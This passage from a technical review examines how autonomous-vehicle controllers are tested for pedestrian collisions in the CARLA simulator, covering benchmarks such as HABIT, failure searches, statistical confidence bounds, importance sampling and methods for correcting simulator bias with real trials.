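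| 18 km/h | 5.0 s | 7.0 m | The car passes behind the pedestrian |
| 30 km/h | 3.0 s | 4.2 m | The car hits the pedestrian |
| 50 km/h | 1.8 s | 2.5 m | The car passes in front of the pedestrian |

A controller that trains on many repeats of this crossing can avoid every collision by approaching such places at 18 km/h or at 50 km/h, without detecting the pedestrian. On a real street, where people don't wait for a car to reach a trigger point, neither speed would be reliable, and the higher one would make any collision much worse. Varying the trigger distance and the walking speed makes this strategy harder to learn, as does starting the pedestrian based on elapsed time instead of the car's position.

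Controllers can also pick up patterns in the direction pedestrians walk. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) reports results for InterFuser, a learned controller that forecasts where other road users will go. When people stepped out from the left and walked to the right, InterFuser still forecast that they would move from right to left, and braked late. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in its training data. A test where pedestrians nearly always come from the right would not reveal the fault.

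### A study of hidden pedestrians

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, tested a new method for driving past places where someone might be hidden. Their study is fairly typical of controller research. It compares the method with several baselines on one street layout, with 50 runs per condition.

The study used CARLA 0.9.10. A simulated Tesla Model 3 drives straight towards an intersection where a parked truck blocks the view. Pedestrians start behind the truck, 13 metres to the side of the car's path, and cross at a constant 1 m/s. The first sets off after a random wait, drawn from a normal distribution centred on 1.5 seconds and cut off at 0 and 10 seconds. The others follow at random intervals centred on 6 seconds. Only elapsed time determines when they start, so the controller cannot rely on a trigger as in the example above.

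The car has a nominal controller that holds its speed and an emergency controller that overrides the nominal one. The emergency controller brakes as soon as a crossing pedestrian is visible, which is too late at high speed. Wang and colleagues therefore added a method that slows the car before anyone appears.

First, they ran the simulation many times from a grid of starting positions and speeds, with only the nominal and emergency controllers. The share of runs without a collision over the next 10 seconds gave a safety probability Ψ for each position p and speed v. During the test, the car looks up Ψ in this table. While Ψ is above a target of 1 − ε, such as 0.95, the car keeps its nominal speed. Otherwise, its acceleration u has to satisfy

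(∂Ψ/∂v) · u + (∂Ψ/∂p) · v ≥ −α(Ψ − (1 − ε)).

The left side is the rate at which the safety probability changes as the car moves and changes speed. The function α multiplies its input by a positive constant, 0.2 in the main tests. When Ψ is below the target, the right side is positive, so the car must drive in a way that raises Ψ. Among the accelerations that meet this condition, the method picks the one closest to the nominal controller's choice. In one example, the car slows as it approaches the intersection and then, past a critical point, speeds up to clear it.

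The table below averages the published results over five combinations of starting distance and speed.

| Controller | How it drives | Runs without a collision: average (range) | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' method | Slows according to the safety probability | 99% (98–100%) | 21.6 s |
| Worst-case | Brakes briefly whenever the estimated risk is above zero | 99% (98–100%) | 37.7 s |
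| Planned stop | Always stops at the intersection, then continues | 96% (94–98%) | 29.9 s |
| Occlusion-aware predictive control | Allows for imaginary pedestrians who might emerge at up to 1 m/s | 89% (82–94%) | 33.6 s |
| Speed tracking | Holds a set speed until the emergency brake takes over | 80% (66–100%) | 17.7 s |
| TransFuser | Learned controller, used as its developers released it | 63% (52–80%) | 22.6 s |

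The new method was as safe as the worst-case controller and much faster. It also met its own safety target in every condition, though 50 runs are too few to measure a small collision probability with any precision. One of TransFuser's published results, 53%, cannot come from exactly 50 runs, so at least one entry is wrong or comes from a different number of runs.

The speed-tracking controller had no collisions over 180 metres at an average of about 20 km/h, but it had a collision in 34% of runs over 120 metres at about 23 km/h. The small difference in speed doesn't explain a gap that large, so a comparison based on only one of these conditions could have been badly misleading.

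#### What the controller was told

The program treated a pedestrian as visible to the emergency controller whenever the car was within 10 metres of the crossing line, the pedestrian was within 6.5 metres of the car's path, and the truck did not block the view. Because the controller did not have to recognise anyone in an image, it never missed a pedestrian who met these conditions and never mistook a signpost for one. However, the 10-metre limit put it at a disadvantage, because a real camera can often pick out a person from much further away.

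Wang and colleagues also gave the new method information about hidden pedestrians, because they computed its safety table using the same pedestrian speed, starting point and waiting times as in the test. A real car would have to estimate how often people step out from behind a particular truck, perhaps from the time of day or a nearby school. It would also have to work out which areas are hidden, which the paper leaves to other systems.

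Wang and colleagues also tried a second pattern of waiting times and a street with no pedestrians. The car's speed profile differed each time, even when no pedestrian appeared, which suggests that it had a matching table for each case. A harder test would pair a table made for one pattern with pedestrians who follow another.

The comparison with TransFuser is therefore uneven. TransFuser had to interpret sensor data and had no information about this crossing. It slowed down for trees and street lights, possibly because it misidentified them as obstacles, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the scene differed too much from its training. The results are good evidence that accurate information about a hidden risk helps a car drive past it safely, but weak evidence about how learned controllers in general cope with hidden pedestrians.

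The simulated stopping distances may also differ from those of real cars. The emergency controller used a constant brake input of 0.05, where 1 is full braking. Wang and colleagues note that small brake commands in CARLA can cause rapid deceleration, but the same command might barely slow a real car.

### HABIT: recorded human motion in CARLA

Pedestrians who walk in a straight line at a constant speed are easy to predict. HABIT (Human Action Benchmark for Interactive Traffic) replaces them with simulated pedestrians that copy recorded human movement.

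Ramesh and colleagues started with about 30,000 motions, mostly from motion-capture collections of everyday activities. A keyword search of the text descriptions for terms such as "walking" cut these to 5,108, and a visual check left 4,730. Software then rebuilt each person's path over the ground and transferred the joint movements to CARLA's pedestrian skeleton. The motions fall into three groups: crossing, attempting to cross and not crossing.

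The benchmark has 110 routes and 12 weather conditions. Each scenario contains 30 vehicles, 20 pedestrians with varied behaviour and 10 more in the background. The program places people at random on sidewalks near the route, where they stand and gesture or look around. They switch to their recorded motion as the ego vehicle approaches. The program reroutes pedestrians who are about to walk into a wall or a parked car, but it lets them collide with moving vehicles.

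Ramesh and colleagues tested three learned controllers. InterFuser and TransFuser both use transformers, a type of neural network, and TransFuser combines camera images with lidar. BEVDriver plans its path using a bird's-eye representation of the scene and a large language model. The table also includes two variants of the benchmark that the team ran only with InterFuser.

| Controller and test | Collisions per km | Average distance per collision | Estimated risk of serious injury | False braking rate | Forecast error |
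|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 5.24 | 191 m | 10.96% | 33% | 1.64 |
| TransFuser | 7.43 | 135 m | 12.94% | 12% | 1.87 |
| BEVDriver | 7.19 | 139 m | 12.35% | not applicable | not applicable |
| InterFuser, all pedestrians idle | 0.16 | 6.25 km | 8.40% | 63.9% | 1.84 |
| InterFuser, all pedestrians from the left | 8.35 | 120 m | 12.19% | 9% | 2.19 |

These controllers had collision rates at or near zero on the CARLA Leaderboard, and InterFuser's was exactly zero. In CARLA's first experiments in 2017, the worst result for driving in traffic was one pedestrian collision every 1.4 km. The much newer controllers tested in HABIT had rates several times higher than that.

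#### Weak controllers or harder pedestrians?

Some of the increase comes from weaknesses in the controllers. InterFuser forecast the wrong direction for people coming from the left, and its collision rate in that variant was 59% higher than on the full benchmark. Where traffic drives on the right, a person coming from the left usually has to cross the opposite lane first, which should give the car more time. But everyone in the variant also tried to cross, while many people in the full benchmark do not, and that difference alone would raise the rate. A matching variant with everyone coming from the right would show how much of the increase is due to direction.

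HABIT is also a harder test. It puts 20 active pedestrians near each route and starts them moving as the car approaches. They may walk straight into the car's path, while CARLA's ordinary pedestrians check for traffic and try to avoid vehicles. The results are per kilometre, so part of the increase may come from more encounters with pedestrians. When the pedestrians stood still, InterFuser's collision rate fell to 0.16 per km, so almost all its collisions in the full test depended on pedestrians moving.

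The recordings make the pedestrians' movements more realistic, but not necessarily the decisions behind them. The people in the motion-capture collections were doing everyday activities, not reacting to an oncoming car, and HABIT sets where and when the recorded movements take place. Real pedestrians often hesitate at the kerb or hurry out of the way when they see a car. A recording can also include a hesitation that has nothing to do with the car in the simulation.

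Both explanations probably contribute, but the published results don't show how much each does. It would help to run a rule-based driver that knows everyone's exact position through the same routes. Most of the collisions would be due to the test if this driver also hit someone every 200 metres, and to the learned controllers if it hit almost nobody. It would be just as useful to know what share of the collisions a car could have avoided by braking as soon as the pedestrian moved.

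Poor graphics are a less likely cause. Ramesh and colleagues tested a person detector trained only on real images, and it did about as well on frames from HABIT as on real photographs. Such a detector can therefore recognize the simulated figures as people, but the three driving controllers have their own perception systems, which may respond differently.

#### Braking for people who do not cross

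A controller could avoid most collisions by stopping whenever anyone is nearby, so HABIT also measures false braking. The false-braking rate is the share of braking events in which no pedestrian actually crossed. InterFuser's rate of 33% means that a third of its braking events were unnecessary by this definition, not that it braked for a third of the people it passed. Ramesh and colleagues did not calculate a rate for BEVDriver because it does not forecast pedestrian movement.

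InterFuser braked unnecessarily more often than TransFuser and hit fewer people. In the idle variant, it once stopped for 12 seconds in front of someone who showed no sign of crossing. The 63.9% in that variant is puzzling because nobody crossed, so the definition should give 100%. The total probably includes braking for traffic lights and other vehicles, in which case the rate also depends on the amount of other traffic.

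The definition of false braking relies on hindsight. A careful driver may slow down when a person steps towards the kerb, and this appears to count as false braking if the person then stops. A low rate can mean that the controller forecasts accurately or that it hardly reacts to people. InterFuser had its lowest rate, 9%, in the variant where it hit the most pedestrians.

#### The injury formula

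HABIT also estimates how badly each collision would injure the pedestrian. The formula gives the probability of a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, at impact speed v:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288v)).

At 5 m/s (18 km/h), the exponent is 3.164 − 1.44 = 1.724 and the probability is about 15%. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), it is about 43%. Ramesh and colleagues take the formula from a 2017 report by Yanagisawa and colleagues for the US road safety agency, and give v in metres per second. With that unit, the risk reaches 50% at 40 km/h. If v were in km/h, the risk would reach 50% at only 11 km/h, a jogging pace, which is not believable. If v were in miles per hour, it would reach 50% at 18 km/h, which also seems far too low.

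The formula gives a 4% chance of serious injury even at zero speed, because a curve of this shape never reaches zero. A pedestrian who brushes against a stationary car would add 4% to the total. This minimum matters when most impacts are slow. If the reported percentages are averages over collisions, InterFuser's 10.96% is what the formula gives when every collision happens at 13 km/h, and TransFuser's 12.94% corresponds to 16 km/h. The 4% minimum would then be more than a third of InterFuser's figure.

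Even so, the estimate accounts for severity, which a collision count does not. Multiplying it by the collision rate gives 0.57 serious injuries per simulated kilometre for InterFuser and 0.96 for TransFuser. TransFuser had 42% more collisions but 67% more estimated serious injuries, because it hit people harder. The comparison between the controllers is more reliable than either figure alone, since both figures depend on the same formula and the same artificial supply of pedestrians.

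### Real people in virtual reality

A more direct way to get realistic reactions is to put a real person into the simulation. *Realistic pedestrian behaviour in the CARLA simulator using VR and mocap* (Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this. A participant walks around an empty room wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion sensors. The headset shows them the simulated street, and a figure in CARLA copies their movements. CARLA has no sound, so the researchers added engine noise, which people use to judge how close a car is.

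Eighteen people aged 24 to 62 took part. Each stood at a virtual copy of a real pedestrian crossing and had been told to cross when they thought it was safe. The approaching car could be programmed to brake gently, brake hard or ignore the pedestrian. A light strip on the front could signal what the car was about to do.

When a person is wearing a headset, simulated time has to match real time, so the simulator cannot pause to finish its calculations. With the car's cameras, lidar and radar running, CARLA produced at most two frames per second, far too few for live use. Martín Serrano and colleagues recorded the live run without the sensors, which raised the rate to about 18 frames per second, then replayed it with the sensors in place to see what the car would have detected.

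The participant could therefore react to the car, but the car could not use its sensors to respond. The recordings can help train or test a system that detects people and predicts where they will walk. They cannot show whether a camera-based controller would have stopped in time, because the person might have walked differently if the controller had braked earlier than the recorded car. A controller that receives exact positions from the simulator needs no rendered sensors, so it might be able to drive live with a human pedestrian.

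The published results cover how real the experience felt, but not how often people got hit. On what appears to be a five-point scale, participants gave average scores of 4.34 for the surroundings, 4.04 for their own virtual body and 3.94 for the car. They found the car's braking too cautious to be threatening, and its movement did little to help them judge where it would stop. These findings matter because people who do not feel threatened may take risks that they would avoid on a street. Even with good graphics, participants also know that the car cannot hurt them.

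### Searching for failures

All the tests described so far use situations that a designer has chosen or drawn at random. Falsification instead searches automatically for situations in which the controller breaks a stated safety requirement. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to a pedestrian crossing in CARLA. It tests the simulator's own emergency braking system, not a learned controller, but the method treats the system as a black box, so it would work for either.

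The search goes through these steps:

1. The researchers state the requirement as □(¬clash), which means "at all times, no clash". A clash occurs when the distance between the car and another road user falls below a set limit.
2. They choose what can vary: the car's starting position, the pedestrian's starting position, speed and acceleration, and the weather.
3. A neural network picks one value for each of these five parameters.
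4. CARLA runs the scenario, and the program calculates a reward. A collision earns 0.25. Smaller amounts, between −0.01 and 0.01, depend on how close the car and the pedestrian end up and how long they are closer than a calculated safe distance.
5. The network adjusts itself to earn more reward, and the process repeats from step 3.

The small rewards matter because collisions may be rare. If only collisions were rewarded, the network would learn nothing from thousands of safe runs. The small rewards score a near miss higher than an easy stop, which guides the search towards dangerous scenarios.

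Karunakaran and colleagues estimate that the five parameters allow about 249,000 combinations, treating each parameter as if it had 12 values. But they list 10, 10, 25, 4 and 10 values for the parameters, which gives 100,000 combinations. The search ran for 4,000 episodes and started to settle on one kind of scenario after about 1,500.

In the collision it selected, the pedestrian walked at 1.24 m/s. The braking system had a short field of view, and the pedestrian stayed outside it for the whole approach, so the car did not slow down enough. In a safe run with the same weather, the pedestrian walked at 1.81 m/s, reached the middle of the road well before the car and was in full view. A designer who assumed that faster pedestrians are always more dangerous might have missed this failure. However, the car started from a different position in each run, so the comparison does not isolate the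 effect of walking speed.

Other searches give the pedestrian more freedom. In earlier work by Koren and colleagues, as described by Karunakaran and colleagues, the search chooses the pedestrian's acceleration at every time step, along with errors in the car's measurements. This can find failures that a fixed walking pattern would miss, but it can also produce a pedestrian who seems to chase the car. Koren and colleagues dealt with this by searching for the most likely failure.

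Two open-source tools make such searches easier to set up. Scenic is a programming language for describing a family of scenes, with a probability distribution for each detail, such as where a pedestrian stands. VerifAI draws scenes from a Scenic description, runs them in a simulator, checks them against the requirement and can use the results to choose the next scenes. Researchers have also used falsification to select cases for a test track.

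#### What a search can prove

One collision proves, without statistics, that a system can break the requirement in that simulator. Other researchers can check the claim by running the same scenario with the same software. The failure is most useful when it has a clear cause. If the car hit the pedestrian because its field of view was too narrow, a real car with the same field of view would have the same blind area, however much the simulator's graphics and brakes differ from reality. If the collision instead depended on an odd feature of CARLA's physics, it could be a false alarm.

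Finding a collision in a search does not show how often such collisions would happen. The search is designed to find them, and once it has found one kind of scenario that produces them, it repeats that scenario with small variations, so the share of its episodes that end in a collision is not a collision rate. Estimating a rate from these failures requires the probability of meeting each scenario on the road.

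A search that finds no failures proves much less than one that does. Karunakaran and colleagues acknowledge that falsification does not provide a statistical argument for safety, and that their search starts at random and so explores different scenarios each time. In 4,000 episodes, it could try at most 4% of the 100,000 combinations, and it tried fewer in practice because the later episodes were similar. A search can also converge on mildly dangerous scenarios and miss a fatal one.

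Testing all 100,000 combinations would close that gap for this list of values if the simulator gives the same result each time, but it would still miss cases outside the list. The walking speeds come from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.46 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.24 m/s, so a child running at 3 m/s would practically never appear. Neither would a pedestrian who turns back halfway, or a second one hidden behind the first.

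## What a simulated collision rate implies statistically

A failure search can show that a controller sometimes hits a pedestrian, but a collision rate also depends on how often each kind of encounter happens. Encounters can be sorted into types, such as ordinary crossings, people who step out from behind parked vehicles, and people standing in an unlit road. The real collision rate per kilometre is then

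real rate = E · Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ,

where E is the number of pedestrian encounters per kilometre, wᵢ is the share of encounters that belong to type i, and pᵢ is the probability that the controller hits the pedestrian in an encounter of that type. The simulated rate has the same form, with the simulator's own values:

simulated rate = E′ · Σᵢ wᵢ′pᵢ′.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the same kind of sum for the probability of failure per scenario. They call the real frequencies wᵢ the operational profile, a term from software engineering.

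If both rates count collisions per encounter, E and E′ drop out. Three errors then separate the collision rate observed in a simulated test from the real one:

- **Sampling error**, observed rate − Σ wᵢ′pᵢ′. The test had a limited number of runs, so chance affected the count.
- **Mix error**, Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)pᵢ′. The test contained too many or too few encounters of some types.
- **Failure-probability error**, Σ wᵢ(pᵢ′ − pᵢ). Within a given type of encounter, the controller fails more or less often in simulation than on the road, perhaps because the simulated brakes are too strong.

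More runs reduce only the sampling error. Zhao and colleagues group all other error as the simulator's bias, which stays the same until someone changes the simulator. Splitting that bias in two is useful because the parts have different remedies. An analyst with good road data can correct the mix of scenarios by reweighting existing results, but correcting the failure probabilities takes physical tests.

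### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller gets through 1,000 independent encounters without a collision. If its probability of a collision in each encounter is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.299%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of collision-free encounters gives approximately the same bound. For a car that has one such encounter every 10 km, a collision probability of 0.3% would mean one collision every 3,300 km on average.

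Small tests leave much higher collision rates possible. In the study of hidden pedestrians by Wang and colleagues, even 50 runs without a collision would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the collision rate, at 95% confidence. Confirming a safety target of 95% at that confidence level would take 59 runs without a collision.

Once collisions occur, the precision of the estimated rate depends on how many there are. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the number of failures needed to estimate a rate to within a fraction δ, with 95% confidence, as (1.96/δ)², so a precision of 20% requires 96 collisions. The imitation learner in the first CARLA experiments had about five pedestrian collisions in 57 km under new weather conditions. If those collisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 35 km to one every 5 km.

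#### Why repeated seeds are not independent encounters

A seed is the number that starts the simulator's sequence of random choices. In a scenario with a pedestrian and a parked van, changing the seed might make the pedestrian start walking a fraction of a second earlier or later, or alter the background traffic, but the street, the van, the light and the walking direction stay the same. If the controller can detect a person in front of that van, it will probably do so under every seed. Running one scenario with 50 seeds therefore gives much less information than running 50 different scenarios.

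Survey statisticians have a standard correction for correlated samples. If each scenario is run m times and the outcomes of runs that share a scenario have correlation ρ, n runs give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. The table applies this correction to 1,000 collision-free runs, with 50 seeds for each of 20 scenarios.

| Correlation between seeds of one scenario | Equivalent independent encounters | Approximate 95% upper bound |
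|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

If no run ends in a collision, a tester cannot estimate the correlation from collisions, but can reasonably use the closest distance between car and pedestrian in each run instead. If that distance hardly changes from seed to seed, the extra seeds have added little information.

If developers fix each collision and rerun the same 1,000 encounters until none ends in a collision, the final result shows only that the repairs worked on those encounters. Supporting the 0.3% bound for new encounters would require a fresh sample.

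### How the mix can reverse a ranking

Controller A is very reliable when people cross normally but hits most of those who step out suddenly. Controller B makes more mistakes at ordinary crossings but handles sudden ones better.

| Test mix | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crossings only | 0.1% | 1% |
| Sudden crossings only | 60% | 30% |
| Half ordinary, half sudden | 30% | 15.5% |
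| One sudden crossing in 1,000 | 0.16% | 1.03% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of sudden and non-sudden crossings, B appears to be about twice as safe as A. But if only one crossing in 1,000 is sudden, A hits fewer than a sixth as many people as B. Running more simulations with the equal mix would not reveal this, because they would only make the estimate of the average collision rate for that mix more precise.

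To compare A and B, readers may only need to know whether sudden crossings make up more or less than 2.9% of real crossings, the share at which A and B have the same overall collision rate. Readers can calculate this threshold only if the benchmark reports results separately for each type of encounter, not just an overall collision rate.

The choice between A and B also depends on how severe the collisions are. In 100,000 crossings with the rarer mix, A has about 100 ordinary collisions and 60 sudden ones, while B has about 1,000 and 30. A is still the safer controller unless a sudden collision does more than 30 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is unlikely if both kinds happen at similar speeds, but possible if nearly all the ordinary collisions are light, low-speed contacts with a car that is braking to a stop.

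The mix can also hide an error in the failure probabilities, because a benchmark with many sudden crossings can produce far more collisions than real roads while still underestimating how often the controller fails. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's crossings are sudden, and A fails only 40% of them in simulation but 60% in reality. Its simulated collision rate is 4.1%, about 25 times the real one. Reweighting these results to the real mix gives 0.14%, slightly below the true 0.16%.

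A difference in mix may also explain part of the gap between collision rates on the Leaderboard and those Ramesh and colleagues found with HABIT.

#### Finding faults and estimating rates

An unrealistic mix of scenarios can still be the right choice for finding faults. Zhao and colleagues compare spreading test runs evenly over scenario types with sampling encounters as often as they occur on the road. If there are 100 types and a budget of 1,000 runs, even testing gives each type ten runs. It then has a 65% chance of finding a fault that appears in 10% of the encounters of one type. If that type makes up one in 10,000 encounters on the road, sampling by road frequency has only about a 1% chance of finding the fault. If the type makes up a fifth of all encounters, sampling by road frequency is almost certain to find it, while even testing still has a 35% chance of missing it.

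Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. They also warn that fixing many faults may barely improve safety if each is extremely rare in use. The number of failures found and fixed therefore does not show how much the real collision rate has fallen.

### Importance sampling

Sampling encounters at their real frequencies avoids the mix error but wastes most runs on uneventful crossings. Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common in the test, then gives each collision less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the real probability of encounter x and Q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated collision probability is

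(1/n) Σ I(xⱼ) · P(xⱼ)/Q(xⱼ),

where n is the number of runs and I(xⱼ) is 1 if run j ended in a collision and 0 otherwise.

For example, if one crossing in 10,000 is sudden, and a controller fails 10% of sudden crossings and no others, its true collision probability is one in 100,000. A million runs at real frequencies would produce about ten collisions, with a standard error of about 32% of the estimate. If half of the simulated crossings are sudden instead, 10,000 runs would include about 5,000 sudden crossings and 500 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again one in 100,000. The standard error falls to about 4% with a hundredth of the runs. Getting the same precision at real frequencies would take more than 50 million runs.

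The method depends on knowing which crossings the controller is likely to fail. If the controller also fails one ordinary crossing in 100,000, its true collision probability doubles. But the 5,000 ordinary crossings in the test have only a 5% chance of including such a failure, so the estimate is usually half the true value. When the test does include one, the failure has a weight of about 2, and the estimate is about ten times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but most individual tests would underestimate the collision probability, and nothing in their results would show this.

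#### Estimating crash rates with trained traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied importance sampling to whole stretches of traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The background vehicles mostly behave like the drivers in recorded data, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability set by a neural network. The training is "dense" because the software discards time steps when no crash is near, which made up more than 99% of the total on the basic two-lane highway.

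In that experiment, each test was 400 metres long. At natural frequencies, the vehicle under test crashed in 1.58 out of every 10 million tests. In the trained traffic, it crashed in 3.21 out of every 1,000, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Reaching a 30% margin of error took 190 million ordinary tests but an average of only 91,000 tests in the trained traffic. At a simulated copy of a German roundabout, the number of tests needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760.

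This is good evidence that the method reduces sampling error. Despite their number, the 234 million ordinary tests are a limited check on accuracy, because they contained only about 37 crashes. A modest error in the weighted rate, or a large one for a rare type of crash, could go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues also tried a variant in which the network learned only from traffic it was controlling at the time, and this variant underestimated the crash rate.

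A real car was then driven on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. Estimating the crash rate took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million ordinary tests on each for the same margin of error. Using a real car removes doubts about the simulated brakes and steering, but the other traffic was still simulated.

A second study, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), trains the sampling to depend on the system's current state. In one example, the method learns to push a tilting object further in the direction it is already leaning. The method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than the alternatives on four sample problems.

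#### The traffic model has to be right

All of these results assume that P, the model of natural traffic, is right. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because the estimates have the same expected value as tests in the simulated natural traffic. They take results in that traffic to represent real-world safety because they built the traffic model from recorded driving. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) likewise defines the crash rate as an average over the "naturalistic distribution", so its estimate can only be as good as that distribution.

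In the example above, if three crossings in 10,000 were actually sudden instead of one, every weight for a sudden crossing would be a third of its correct value. The estimate would also be a third of the true value, but its standard error would still be about 4%, because the standard error doesn't account for mistakes in the assumed frequency of sudden crossings.

The Michigan model covers moving vehicles and the layout of the road but not pedestrians, and it leaves weather and other conditions for later work. A pedestrian version would need data on how often people step into the road, from where, at what speed, and how they respond to an approaching car. The recorded movements in HABIT do not provide these frequencies.

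### Can simulated miles replace road miles?

People usually cite a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock to explain why simulation is needed. Kalra and Paddock used 2013 US rates for human drivers to calculate how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. All figures below are for 95% confidence.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
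|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the same zero-failure calculation as the 1,000 clean encounters. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. These rates include everyone killed or injured, so a demonstration limited to pedestrian deaths would take longer. The software is also likely to change during that time, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that changes can require new evidence.

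A fleet can drive enough miles but in the wrong mix of conditions. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop observed that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could settle the question for crashes within a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, answered that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for the human drivers. A million miles on sunny suburban roads would not show that a fleet is safe outside a city school in the rain.

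Simulation seems to offer a solution, because simulated miles cost little and endanger nobody. The US National Science Foundation announcement *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* says the Michigan method cuts the required miles by orders of magnitude while keeping the test unbiased. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road testing, but they expect uncertainty to remain even with such methods.

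Simulation makes it practical to reduce sampling error. Many computers can run encounters in parallel, importance sampling reduces the number needed for a given precision, and testers can rerun the whole test after each software update.

The frequency of each kind of encounter has to be measured on the road, and the most dangerous encounters are often the ones with the least data. By RAND's formula, measuring the frequency of an encounter that happens once per million miles to within 20% takes 96 occurrences, or about 96 million miles of observation. This is still much easier than measuring the collision rate directly on the road. Ordinary cars with cameras can collect the data, nobody has to be hit, and the same frequencies can be used for every later version of the software, though they may need updating if people begin to behave differently around automated cars.

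Simulating more miles does not correct an error in the failure probabilities. If a controller hits pedestrians half as often in simulation as it would in identical encounters on the road, ten billion simulated miles will produce an estimate of half the real rate, with a very small margin of error. Using RAND's benchmark for deaths adds more uncertainty, because it also requires predicting which collisions would be fatal.

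### Correcting the simulator with real tests

Several recent methods use a small number of real tests to check or correct a large number of simulated ones. Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether a simulator is close enough to reality. It checks, at a chosen confidence level, whether the real and simulated failure rates agree within a chosen tolerance.

The worked example uses invented numbers and counts near misses as failures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points is 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the simulated runs raises it only to 91%. The developers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and narrowly meets the 95% requirement. A final test of 50,000 runs gives a simulated rate of 2.83%, with a 95%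 interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

That last interval describes only the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone give a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%, and a tolerance of two percentage points is large for a rate of about 3%. Developers may also adjust the simulator until it reproduces a chance result in the road sample. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that misses the same failures may then pass the check. They suggest combining the check with evidence about the physical models and how carefully the simulator was developed.

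Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the simulated result instead. Their method, SureSim, runs some real trials and repeats each in simulation under matching conditions. The average difference within these pairs measures the simulator's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(average of many simulated results) + (average of real − simulated result over the pairs).

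Suppose a controller hits the pedestrian in 10% of 10,000 simulated encounters. Researchers repeat 100 of these encounters on a track with a dummy, and the car hits it in 15 of them, compared with nine in the matching simulations. The correction is six percentage points, and adding this to the 10% simulated rate gives an estimate of 16%. The estimate's precision depends on whether the real and simulated collisions happen in the same encounters.

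| Result of the 100 pairs | Collision in both | Only on the track | Only in simulation | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same encounters | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2.8 points |
| Mostly different encounters | 4 | 11 | 5 | 4.0 points |

The track tests alone would give 15% with a standard error of 3.6 points. Adding the simulator improves the estimate when it predicts individual outcomes fairly well and worsens it when it does not, even though the totals are the same in both rows. Running a million simulated encounters instead of 10,000 would barely change either standard error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

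Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot arm that picks up objects. They used 60 paired trials and scored each from 0 to 1. For one controller, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. In another experiment the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed. When they tried up to 50,000 simulated trials, the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

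SureSim reduces the number of real trials by a quarter, which is useful, and its results don't depend on the simulator being accurate. The Michigan method uses importance sampling to achieve a thousandfold reduction, but only in tests run within a traffic model that is assumed to be right, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Researchers have also combined simulation with recorded driving using control variates, an older technique that adjusts the real average according to how strongly the simulated and real results are correlated. Badithela and colleagues warn that its confidence intervals can be too narrow when there are few real trials. In some of their tests, the intervals missed the true value more often than they should have, and adding simulated trials could make this worse.

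These corrections are difficult to apply to pedestrian collisions because SureSim's guarantee requires the paired trials to be a random sample of the situations that matter. Researchers can stage a set of crossings with a dummy, but they cannot draw crossings at random from a city's streets and repeat them on a track. The paired trials can therefore correct the failure probabilities for the staged encounters, but researchers still need road data to determine how often each kind of encounter occurs.

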